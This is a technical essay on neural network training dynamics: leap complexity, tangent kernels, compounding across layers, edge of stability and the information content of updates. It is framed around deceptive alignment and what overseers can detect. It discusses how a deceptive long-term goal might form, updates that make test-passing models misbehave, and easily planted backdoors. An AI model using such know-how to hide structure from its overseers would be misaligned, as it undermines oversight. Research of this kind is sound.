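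Correlation with the output measures whether part of the answer helps predict it. The correlation between x₁ and the output x₁·x₂·x₃ is the average of (x₁·x₂·x₃)·x₁. Since x₁·x₁ is always 1, this equals the average of x₂·x₃, which is 0. For the pair x₁·x₂, the correlation is the average of x₃, which is also 0. A predictor that uses only two of the three relevant inputs therefore does no better than chance.

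Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃. This function contains the same product, but its correlation with x₁ is 1, so a network can learn that term immediately. Learning x₁·x₂ then reduces the error further, and so does learning the full product. Researchers call this a staircase. The table gives the average squared error remaining after a network learns each term.

| Terms learned so far | Error when the target is x₁·x₂·x₃ | Error when the target is the staircase |
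|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₁·x₂ and x₁·x₂·x₃ | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty is finding the relevant inputs, since 100 inputs give 161,700 possible triples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a parity is simple to describe once the relevant set is known. It also gives a classical limit on learners that use only averages over the data, each with some error. To learn arbitrary parities, such a learner needs either exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. A gradient is such an average. A learner that uses individual examples can do far better, because it can treat each example as an equation and solve for the relevant set.

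A network can still learn small parities by gradient descent, because its neurons start with small random weights on every input. A neuron with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ has a small x₁·x₂·x₃ term in its response, proportional to w₁·w₂·w₃. The slope for w₁ is therefore proportional to w₂·w₃, which is small but not 0.

Suppose that k weights start at 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. Two weights reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time, three after 99, and four after about 5,000. The growth time depends far more on how many parts have to grow together than on whether they depend on one another.

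### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalizes this idea into a measure called the leap. A target function can be written as a sum of products, and the products can be ordered to keep the largest number of new variables added in any one step as small as possible. That number is the function's leap. The staircase has a leap of 1 because each term adds one variable. The product x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄ has a leap of 4. The function x₁ + x₁·x₂·x₃ + x₂·x₃·x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇ also has a leap of 4, since its last term adds four variables to the three already in use.

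If the input has d numbers, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training needs about

d^max(leap − 1, 1) updates,

leaving out logarithmic factors and a few exceptional functions. Each update in their analysis uses one fresh example. For a product of eight variables among 100 inputs, the formula gives 100⁷, or a hundred trillion updates. Adding the product of the first four variables to the target as a middle step reduces this to about a million. A full staircase needs only about 100. These figures omit constants, so they are useful for comparison and not as forecasts.

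The middle steps help only because the network changes its internal features as it learns. Kernel methods, which keep their features fixed, need at least on the order of 100⁸ examples in all three cases.

The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs and networks with two layers of weights. They trained the layers one at a time, with an extra step to keep the weights bounded. They also ran ordinary training on a network with 100 inputs, using a target whose four terms introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables in turn. The error fell in four drops separated by long plateaus, and the network learned the terms in order.

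On each level stretch the network is near a saddle, a point where the slope is almost zero although the loss can still fall in some direction. Wheaton's starting point, with a and h both at 0, is also a saddle. Gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there, but small positive values of a and h would be enough to make them grow if longer goals had no disadvantage.

### Progress that the loss does not show

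A flat loss curve during such a stretch can make the network appear to be trying combinations at random until it hits the right one. Barak and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* by training several kinds of neural network on parities of k relevant bits among n. The networks learned the parities, with abrupt transitions in their training curves, after a number of updates that grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. That is close to the theoretical limit for learners that use averages.

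Barak and colleagues showed that the networks were not searching at random, although random search would take a similar time. The slopes for the relevant inputs are slightly larger than those for the rest, so training amplifies the right weights all along, but this progress doesn't show in the loss or the error rate. Abbe and colleagues calculated that the initial gradient's correlation is about d times as large for relevant inputs as for irrelevant ones, where d is the number of inputs. For a product of four variables among 100 inputs, the correlation is about 0.001 for a relevant input and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one.

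The three growing weights from the earlier example behave this way. After 90 of the 99 units of time, each has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but their product is still only 0.001. If that product measures how much of the target the network produces, the squared error has fallen only from 1 to 0.998. Nearly all of the improvement comes in the last few units. Someone tracking the weights would have seen it coming well before it showed in the loss.

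This supports internal monitoring, but in an unusually easy setting, because the researchers chose the relevant inputs themselves and knew which weights to examine. The signal can also be very faint at first. Abbe and colleagues proved for their simplified training that if first-layer training stops early enough, the layer's weights have moved by less than their tiny starting size. In a narrow network, no adjustment of the output layer can then recover a useful part of the function.

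### What newer theory adds

Carlsmith's remark about high-dimensional spaces suggests that a downhill path to a complicated structure may exist even when nobody can imagine it. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a case where such a path exists but is too flat for gradient descent to follow in a reasonable time. It studies the parity of all n inputs in a tree-shaped network and shows that a path of descent exists from the chosen starting point, and that no false minimum of the kind it considers blocks the way. But any such path has order at least n/2, so it is almost level at the beginning. Along a path of order 10, a move of 0.1 changes the loss by about one part in ten billion.

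The training data can make such structure easier to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a chain of parities in which each answer depends on three bits. If training reveals one of the bits as part of a worked solution, the network only has to learn a two-bit parity, which takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the sequence. Without the hint, one would expect it to need more examples, even though the structure to be learned is the same.

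The limits also depend on the learning method. For parities of r normally distributed inputs, *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that needs on the order of d^(r/2) examples. For four relevant inputs among 100, that is 10,000 examples, whereas the formula for ordinary one-pass training gives a million updates. Abbe and colleagues conjectured a similar reduction for neural networks that train repeatedly on the same examples. Changing the training method may therefore change which structures are slow to learn.

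The final combination can be hard to learn even after a network has learned all the parts. Abbe and colleagues describe a function in which simple terms reveal every relevant variable, and a last term multiplies many of them together. The function's leap is 1, but the last term may still be hard for an ordinary network to learn. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) handles this with a stricter class, hierarchical staircase functions, which limits how many earlier terms may go into each new one. Some functions that satisfy the older staircase condition exceed any fixed limit of this kind.

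Researchers are also looking for better measures of what a partly trained network can learn next. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) proposes effective width, which is based on the diversity of the network's internal features. It relates to both what the network can represent and what information its gradients can contain. Such a measure would be useful because how easily an update can add a structure depends heavily on what earlier updates have built.

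### From parities to goals

These results apply to deceptive alignment only by analogy. The inputs to a parity are independent random bits, while a model's knowledge, plans and goals share weights and develop together. No theorem gives the leap of a deceptive goal. The general pattern does carry over. Greedy updates are slow to learn a structure if its parts don't reduce the loss until all of them are present, but greediness does not prevent training from building a structure out of parts that each reduced the loss on their own.

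On this reading, the theory supports Wheaton less than one might expect. A function with a leap of 2 takes about as many updates as one with a leap of 1, apart from logarithmic factors, so needing two properties at once is only a mild obstacle. Needing four properties that are useless separately would be a serious obstacle. But ordinary tasks reward goal pursuit, an understanding of what developers want and at least some knowledge of the model's own situation, so the long-term goal is the property most in doubt.

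Wheaton's threshold is a stronger objection, and parities do not capture it. In a parity, once the other weights are above 0, a slightly larger weight always brings a slightly larger benefit. If a goal that reaches slightly further brings no benefit until it extends past the end of oversight, training has no faint signal to amplify, and more updates will not help.

Developers may remove part of that obstacle. A company that wants a model to manage long projects might train it on tasks lasting an hour, then a day, then a week. Each increase in how far ahead the model plans would then earn reward on the next set of tasks. Training would not reward planning beyond the length of the longest task. Whether the model's goals would extend further depends on how it generalises, which the leap formula does not cover.

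## How far one update can move a network's outputs

The leap formula estimates how many updates a network needs to learn a function, but not how much each update changes the network's outputs. If an update is short enough, anyone with the weights, the batch and a test input can use gradients to predict the change in output before making the update.

### The first-order estimate

Take a network with a single output f(x), and train it on one example, an input x whose correct output is y. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient of this loss is the error, f(x) − y, times ∇f(x), the gradient of the output itself. One update therefore changes the weights by

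Δθ = −η × (f(x) − y) × ∇f(x).

Now take a different input, x′. If its output responded to the weights in a straight line, we could find the change by multiplying ∇f(x′) with Δθ entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives the first-order estimate:

change in f(x′) ≈ −η × K(x′, x) × (f(x) − y).

Here K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′)·∇f(x) measures how similar the gradients of the network's output are at the two inputs. It is large when changing the same weights moves both outputs in the same direction, zero when the outputs depend on no weights in common, and negative when raising one output lowers the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel.

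If the learning rate is 0.01, the similarity is 20, and the output on the training example is 0.3 too low, the output on x′ will rise by an estimated 0.06. A batch changes the output by the average of its examples' separate effects. Adam complicates the calculation because it rescales each weight's contribution to the similarity and adds momentum from earlier batches.

For the contract model, an update computed on a lease will change the summary of a "copper lantern" contract only to the extent that the two documents have similar gradients. A developer who has such a contract could calculate the effect in advance. But the formula requires a specific x′, so it doesn't help a developer who has never thought of the phrase.

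The estimate holds for any network with a smooth response, provided the update is small enough. A much stronger theory treats K as fixed throughout training, so the starting network determines everything that follows. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it changes during training in networks of ordinary width. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists further assumptions behind the theory, including an infinitesimal learning rate and weights that stay close to their starting values.

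Fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model, may come closer to these conditions. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel if a penalty holds the weights near their starting point. The quality of the match depends on the strength of the penalty. However, a network with a fixed kernel can only reweight the features it started with. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about hidden structure, because it rules out by assumption the changes in internal features that worry an overseer.

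### The estimate for a language model

A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. These outputs, called logits, are raw scores, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the first-order estimate for this case:

change in log-probabilities on x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y).

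G is the error, which with the usual loss equals the model's predicted probabilities minus the target (1 for the correct token and 0 for all others). K is now a matrix because each token's logit has its own gradient. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities. The formula omits a remainder that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

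Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. Then G is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). For simplicity, let x′ be the same input and let η × K multiply each entry by 0.1. The logits change by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09, and the probabilities become about 0.68, 0.205 and 0.114. The second token becomes slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because the first token's logit fell further.

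When the training example is a whole response, Ren and Sutherland add up the contributions of all its tokens. The similarity then depends on the responses as well as the prompts, because the model predicts each token from the text before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complication by applying the single-token formula to the first token of the reply.

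Ren and Sutherland illustrate the estimate with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After an update on a picture of a 4, the network gives other 4s a higher probability of being a 4. It does the same for some 9s, because the two digits look alike and have similar gradients. Its predictions for pictures that look nothing like a 4 barely change. These side effects accumulate over many updates, and the network eventually gives noticeable probability to 9 when shown a 4.

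Updates can also raise the probability of outputs that no training example recommended. Some methods train a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland show that most of the probability taken from the rejected response goes to whichever output was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and an update pushes down only the last. With the same simplified K as before, the second response loses about 7% of its probability and the first gains about 1%, although neither was in the training data.

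The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely. It may explain why training with these methods for too long can make the preferred response less likely too. Because of this effect, reading the batch is a poor way for an overseer to predict which behaviour an update will strengthen.

### Compounding across layers

A deep network applies its layers in sequence, so a change in one layer alters what all the later layers receive. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues, 2020) begins with a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = a·b·x. If a and b each grow by 1%, the output grows by 2.01%. A first-order estimate gives 2%, because it omits the 0.01% that comes from the two changes acting together.

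With more layers, the extra part can dominate. If each of L layers changes by a fraction e of its size, then under ideal conditions the relative change in the output is at most

(1 + e)^L − 1.

For 100 layers and e = 0.001, the bound on the output's relative change is about 10%, hardly more than the sum of the separate changes. For e = 0.01, the sum is 100% but the bound is about 170%. For e = 0.1, the output could change by nearly 14,000 times its original size.

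The ideal conditions are very strict. Bernstein and colleagues' theorem covers plain multilayer networks and multiplies the expression above by (κ²β/α)^L. Here κ limits how unevenly a weight matrix, or the change to it, stretches different inputs. The ratio β/α does something similar for the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function between layers. The factor has no effect only if κ and β/α both equal 1. With 100 layers and β/α = 1, it is about 7 when κ = 1.01 and more than 10⁶⁰ when κ = 2.

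So the short formula is a model of how changes compound, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful for most real networks. Bernstein and colleagues also treat the formula as a modelling assumption when they apply it to how quickly the gradient changes. To test it, they trained networks of 2 and 16 layers to read handwritten digits and paused training at ten points. At each point, they moved every layer along its gradient by a chosen fraction of the layer's size. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the gradient changed roughly exponentially with that fraction. In the 2-layer network, the changes were much milder.

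The formula gives an upper bound, because changes in different layers can cancel. If 50 of 100 multipliers grow by 1% and the other 50 shrink by 1%, the output changes by only about 0.5%. Cancellation is less likely on the batch used to compute the update than on an unrelated input, because the update moves every layer in a direction that reduces the loss on that batch.

One update to the largest Pythia model could move each weight by roughly 0.00012. If the typical weight in a layer had a size of 0.02 and every weight moved by the full amount, the layer would change by 0.6%, so e would be 0.006. Over 100 such layers, the formula gives about 82%. Most updates would move most weights by less than this, but a change in the fourth decimal place of each weight isn't necessarily small.

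Modern language models have residual connections, which can greatly reduce how far an update moves the output. A residual layer adds its result to its input and passes on the sum, whereas a plain layer passes on only its result. Suppose each of 100 residual layers adds 1% to the signal it receives. If an update changes every layer's contribution by 1%, then each layer multiplies the signal by 1.0101 instead of 1.01. The final output changes by about 1%, compared with up to 170% under the formula for plain layers.

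This calculation assumes that all contributions point in the same direction. In a real network, they can partly cancel, so the final signal may be much smaller than the individual contributions, and the relative change correspondingly larger. Later layers also take the altered outputs of earlier layers as input. Residual connections therefore make strong compounding less likely but don't rule it out.

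### Identical outputs, different responses

The similarity K depends on the weights, and different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, the network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x returns every input unchanged whether its weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

The gradient of the output with respect to w₁ is w₂·x, and with respect to w₂ it is w₁·x. At x = 1, the similarity of the input with itself is therefore w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. The table shows the effect of one update on each network, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a target of 1.5.

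| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 before the update | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Change according to the first-order estimate | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Output at x = 1 after the update | 1.01 | 1.50 |

The first network barely moves, while the second reaches its target in one update. Their outputs were identical on every input beforehand, so output tests cannot put a limit on the effect of the next update. The same is true of larger networks with ReLU, a common activation function that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

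Adam reduces the gap in this example but doesn't close it. If each weight rises by 0.01, the first network's output rises by about 2% and the second's by about 10%. The second changes more because 0.01 is a tenth of one of its weights. This is why Bernstein and colleagues measure changes relative to the size of each layer.

An overseer who can read the weights can easily compute w₁² + w₂². In a large model, the overseer could calculate gradients for a set of sensitive inputs and see how strongly a planned batch would change the outputs on them. Someone who can only query the model can't do this, and researchers have built language models that pass tests as they are but behave badly after one ordinary update.

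### When the straight line fails

The first-order estimate treats the slope as constant over the update, but the slope changes as the weights move, and it changes quickly when sharpness is high. Plain gradient descent tends to become unstable once the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on all of their data at every update and found that the sharpness tended to rise until it reached this threshold and then hover at or just above it. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold was 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction. The swings were too small to affect the loss at first, but after about 215 updates the loss spiked. It then resumed an uneven decline.

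Developers could avoid this regime with a smaller learning rate, but training would take many more updates. Cohen and colleagues calculated that one image classifier would need at least 16,622 updates at a learning rate small enough to keep training stable throughout. With a far larger learning rate, it finished training in 329 updates. They observed the same pattern in many other networks, including a small language model.

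At the edge of stability, the straight-line estimate can get even the direction of the change in loss wrong. It predicts that an update will lower the loss, and a shorter update would, but the one that training makes sometimes raises it. Adding curvature to the estimate isn't enough if the curvature is treated as constant, because the estimate then predicts that the swings will grow forever, while real training recovers.

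The two-weight network is simple enough to follow through such an episode. Start again from (10, 0.1) with a target of 1.5, but raise the learning rate to 0.03. The threshold is now about 67, well below the network's sharpness of about 100. The outputs at x = 1 after each of the first eight updates are roughly

2.5, −0.5, 5.5, −6.4, 16.7, −24.7, 29.5 and −4.5.

After that, the output climbs smoothly to 1.5. The swings have reduced w₁² + w₂² from 100 to about 8, which makes the network much less sensitive, so the same learning rate is now safe.

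*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why large networks recover in a similar way. When the weights are displaced by a distance x along the most curved direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. Moving against the gradient therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. The effect is negligible while the swings are small but grows quickly as they widen. Eventually the sharpness falls below the threshold and the swings shrink.

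The exact path during such an episode is hard to predict. When the weights swing in several directions at once, the motion is often chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to different paths. The average path is much more predictable. The same 2024 paper derives an equation for it, called a central flow, that closely matched the long-run course of training in a range of networks. The derivation is informal, and the experiments used full-batch training, so the central flow isn't yet a theory of how developers train large language models.

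More rigorous analysis exists for simpler cases. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that behaves the same way and proves why training on it ends with the sharpness close to the threshold. Research continues, with papers such as *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

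With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a fixed value, although large learning rates and small batches both keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues did find a comparable effect in that setting, in which an update sometimes raised the loss, even averaged over the choice of batch, when a smaller update would have lowered it.

This makes it harder for an overseer to interpret the difference between two consecutive versions of a model, because much of that difference may be a swing that the next update reverses. Comparing averages over many updates would remove the swings, but it could also hide a change that lasted only a few updates.

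Instability also loosely limits how sensitive the network can be to an update. For squared error, the tangent kernel's largest eigenvalue on the training data, which measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, equals that of a standard approximation to the curvature. Cohen and colleagues note that Kopitkov and Indelman had already observed in 2020 that this value rose during training and then levelled off at 2 divided by the learning rate. In the two-weight network, an update at that level moves the output by about twice its error, from below the target to the same distance above it. If the network responded much more strongly, training would be unstable. This limit applies only to inputs in the training data, so a contract with "copper lantern" in it could have a much larger gradient without destabilising training, as long as no such contract appeared there.

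### Thresholds in behaviour

A small change in outputs can still make a large difference to what a system does. Suppose a model that reviews loan applications gives "approve" a probability of 0.499 and "reject" 0.501, and the developers always use the more likely token. An update that moves 0.002 from "reject" to "approve" reverses the decision. In a longer text, the first changed token also becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the rest of the answer may change too. If the system instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the same update would alter about one decision in 500.

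A model is safer from such reversals when the top choice has a wide lead. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, turn this into a bound. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. If the sensitivity is the most that the logits can change per unit of distance in the weights, then any weight change that reverses the choice must have a length of at least

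margin ÷ (√2 × sensitivity).

Rearranging the steepness inequality from the continuity argument gives a minimum distance the weights must move before an answer can change. For one picture and one image classifier, Evans and Tanner report a margin of 2.55 and a sensitivity of about 564, so no weight change shorter than about 0.003 should alter the answer. When they removed progressively more weights, the answer first changed at a distance of about 0.091, nearly 30 times the minimum. An update aimed at changing the answer might need a shorter distance, since removing weights is not aimed at that.

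Such a bound could in principle certify that an update is harmless, but it has two weaknesses. The sensitivity is estimated at the current weights and could be higher a short distance away, which would make the true minimum smaller. The bound also covers only one input at a time, so it provides no assurance about untested inputs.

Small movements in individual weights can also add up to a large total distance. If each of the 12 billion weights in the largest Pythia model moved by 0.00012, the total distance would be about 13. We can't compare that directly with 0.003, which comes from a much smaller network of a different kind. But a developer can't assume that an update falls below the minimum just because no single weight moved far.

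Long tasks also amplify small changes. Suppose a model must complete 100 independent steps and a single failure ruins the task. If the chance of success at each step is 0.97, the model completes the task with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If an update raises the chance per step to 0.99, that probability rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is more than seven times as high.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumptions. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would start from a higher rate of success and gain less. A jump from 0.97 to 0.99 is also large for one ordinary update, since it removes two-thirds of the errors. If an update raised the chance per step only from 0.97 to 0.971, success on the whole task would go from about 4.8% to 5.3%. Multiplying steps together makes success on the whole task rise more steeply, but it can't produce a sudden change unless something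 in the model has already changed appreciably.

The length of the test tasks will affect what an overseer notices. On tasks of 10 steps, the jump in per-step success probability from 0.97 to 0.99 would raise the overall success rate from about 74% to 90%, which might pass for routine progress. On tasks of 100 steps, the same update would raise it from about 5% to 37%.

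## How much new content one gradient can write into the weights

An update can reverse a model's decision or greatly improve its success on a long task while writing almost no new content into the weights. But an update that teaches the model a random 40-digit string has to write the whole string into the weights. The gradient's structure and the information in the batch both limit how much an update can write.

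### A sum of outer products

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. At each token position in the batch, a matrix W takes a list of numbers a, called the activation, and produces another list, y = Wa. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y at that position. The position then contributes the outer product δaᵀ to the gradient of W. This is a table whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢ × aⱼ. For N positions, the full gradient is

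δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δ_N a_Nᵀ.

If δ = (1, −2) and a = (3, 0, 1), the table's rows are (3, 0, 1) and (−6, 0, −2). The second row is −2 times the first, so the table has only one independent row, which means its rank is 1. A sum of N such tables has rank at most N.

The rank of a weight matrix's gradient is at most the number of token positions in the batch. A single 20-token sentence therefore gives a gradient of rank at most 20, even for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. This limit hardly matters in pretraining, because a Pythia batch has about 2.1 million positions, far more than the matrix has rows or columns.

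A plain gradient update changes the matrix's response to an input v by −η times the sum of δₜ(aₜ·v) over all positions, which is 0 if v is perpendicular to every activation in the batch. An update on leases therefore couldn't change how the matrix responds to a direction that only "copper lantern" activates. This protection is weak in practice because the direction would have to be perpendicular to the activations at millions of positions, and the update also changes earlier layers, which determine the matrix's inputs.

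### Why updates concentrate in fewer directions

Many token positions push the weights in similar directions. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies models that learn from a teacher's feedback on every token, notes that two positions can count as separate training targets but produce nearly the same update.

In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) measured this concentration in the matrices that determine which other tokens each position draws on. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the 50 strongest of 1,024 activation directions held on average 44% of the activations' energy (the sum of their squares), compared with 5% if the energy were spread evenly. Since activations are one of the two factors in every outer product, the gradient is concentrated too. When Ruscio and Thompson paired each δ with the activation from a different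 position, the concentration hardly changed.

They then trained copies of the model with Adam for 128 updates on three kinds of data. The table shows their results, converted to the share of energy in the 50 strongest input directions.

| Training | Raw gradient | One Adam update | Accumulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | 49% | 29% | 33% |
| Imitating preferred answers | 37% | 15% | 15% |
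| Comparing preferred and rejected answers | 37% | 15% | 15% |

A plain sum of the gradients stayed about as concentrated as the raw gradient, so the loss of concentration came from Adam. The contributions from different positions also largely cancelled, so the length of the summed gradient was only 6% to 9% of their total length.

Although concentrated, the raw gradient was not low-rank, since at least half of its energy lay outside the 50 strongest activation directions. The concentration is much weaker in finished models. Across 14 comparisons of public models before and after fine-tuning, these directions held on average about twice the share of the change expected by chance. For a model 4,096 directions wide, that is only 2.4%, so an overseer who examined only these directions would miss nearly all of the accumulated change. Ruscio and Thompson attribute the weaker concentration to Adam's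 effect over much longer training, although they isolated that effect only in the small model.

### How the optimizer changes the rank

Adam can raise the rank because it rescales each entry of the matrix separately. At its first update, the running averages contain only the current gradient, so each entry moves by almost the full learning rate, and only the sign of its gradient is kept. Suppose two token positions produce the gradient on the left.

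| Gradient | Signs |
|---|---|
| 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +1, −1, −1 |
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1 |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | +1, +1, +1 |

The gradient has rank 2, since its middle row is the average of the other two, but the matrix of signs has rank 3. The same pattern works at any size, so a gradient from two positions could give a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix a full-rank Adam update. Adam also changes the output for perpendicular inputs, which a plain gradient step leaves unchanged. For example, the gradient on the left maps the input (1, −2, 1) to zero, but the signs map it to (2, −2, 0).

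Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, averages recent gradients and then gives all the directions in the average roughly equal strength. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, the first holds 99% of the energy (the total squared strength) beforehand and about a third afterwards. In exact arithmetic, this adds no rank to the average, but it greatly amplifies the weak directions. The average can have a higher rank than the newest gradient because it includes gradients from earlier batches.

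The rank of an update is a poor measure of how much new content the batch added to the weights, because the optimizer can turn a gradient with only two directions into a high-rank update by rescaling it.

### What one step can learn in a two-layer network

Counting directions doesn't show whether any of them are useful. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed what a network learns from its first update. Their network has N hidden units and computes

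f(x) = (1/√N) × the sum over all units of cᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is a smooth activation function and the input weights wᵢ and output weights cᵢ start at random values. Each input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and each label is a fixed target function of x plus noise. The theory describes the limit in which d, N and the number of examples n all grow in proportion. One update on all n examples changes only the input weights, using squared error. Ba and colleagues then fit new output weights to fresh examples, with a penalty on large weights.

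The gradient is a sum of n outer products, yet it is nearly rank 1. At the start of training, the network's output is close to 0, so each example's error is roughly minus its label y. The slope of σ varies between units and examples, but the variation averages out in the sum, so each example contributes roughly a constant times y·x·cᵀ, where c lists the output weights. Since c is the same for every example, the contributions add up to a single outer product. The update therefore moves the input weights along the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels, a direction that estimates the linear part of the target.

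How much this helps depends on the learning rate. If it stays fixed as the network grows, the update improves on the random starting features, but the network still cannot beat the best linear predictor. For a target that depends on one direction and an activation function with odd symmetry, this limit holds after any fixed number of such updates. If the learning rate grows in proportion to √N, the total change in the weights is comparable in size to the starting weights. One update can then be enough to learn a nonlinear target, but only for certain pairs of target and activation function. Ba and colleagues expect that learning good features usually takes more than one update, even for targets that depend on a single direction.

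Their small-step results also show that below a certain learning rate, the update still improves the features, but the new direction doesn't stand out from the random weights, even in a list of the matrix's strongest directions. Someone who had saved the old weights could easily find the change by subtracting them, but someone with only the new weights could not find it by looking for an unusually strong direction.

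Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, worked out how many directions one step can learn when the target depends on several. They also use a two-layer network, normally distributed inputs and squared error, and they train the input weights first. The learning rate grows with the number of hidden units. The required batch size depends on the number of inputs, d, as follows:

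- A batch of order d is enough to learn one direction, provided that the target has a linear part.
- Learning several directions in one step takes a batch of at least order d².
- Harder directions take a batch of order d^ℓ, where ℓ is the lowest degree at which the target has any component. This ℓ is related to the leap of Abbe and colleagues, which measures the largest jump between terms.

With 1,000 inputs, these batch sizes are about a thousand, a million and, for ℓ = 3, a billion examples, ignoring constants. But if the target has a linear part, it dominates the gradient, and the step learns only that part's direction, however large the batch is.

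Several gradient steps can learn much more than one. If each step uses a fresh batch with on the order of d examples, two steps are enough to learn the staircase z₁ + z₁·z₂, because the first finds z₁ and the second finds z₂. For the target z₁ + z₂·z₃, however, no fixed number of steps with batches of this size will find z₂ and z₃.

Abbe and colleagues needed on the order of d updates to learn a staircase function because each update used one example. Dandi and colleagues need only a fixed number of updates, with roughly the same total number of examples. A developer who uses larger batches may therefore give an overseer far fewer intermediate versions to inspect, even though the network learns the same function.

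These theorems apply to networks with random starting weights, so they don't limit what an update can do once earlier updates have built useful features. A Pythia batch contains about twice 1,024² tokens, but neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so we can't use the theorems to work out how many directions it can teach. A later theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), shows that, in an idealised, fully trained model, feature learning lets an attacker plant a hidden trigger with a weaker signal.

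### Bits per episode and bits per batch

The batch also limits how much an update can learn about the data or the reward. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares this limit for two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learns to predict every token of a given text. In reinforcement learning, it writes a whole response, called an episode, and receives a reward at the end. A common method, the policy gradient, computes the update from

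advantage × gradient of the response's log-probability.

The advantage measures how much better the reward was than average. It is the only factor that depends on what the developers reward. If it can take only two values, an episode provides at most one bit of information about the reward, even if the response is thousands of tokens long.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per update and sampled 16 answers to each, for a total of 512 episodes. Each episode provides at most about one bit about the reward, so one update could absorb at most about 512 bits. Thinking Machines puts the loss on typical language-model text at around 1 bit per token, which gives an upper estimate of the information a model would need to store to memorise the text. At that rate, a batch of 2.1 million tokens contains about 2.1 million bits, roughly 4,000 times as many.

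A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per episode on average, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits. If every attempt fails, the advantage is always 0 and the model learns nothing. A single update can exceed the one-bit limit on the average, because a rare success carries more information. For example, a success with odds of one in a million carries about 20 bits.

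Thinking Machines tested the argument with LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, rank-1 LoRA performed as well as training all the weights. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The rank-1 addition to the 8-billion-weight model had about 3 million weights. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank LoRA kept up with full training at first and then fell behind. One direction per matrix can therefore be enough for reinforcement learning, but full training may still change many more.

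*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) suggests a reason for the contrast. In supervised training, the model has to absorb many bits about the example answers, and only some of these matter for the task. A reward makes the relevant features of a response distinguishable because only those features correlate with it.

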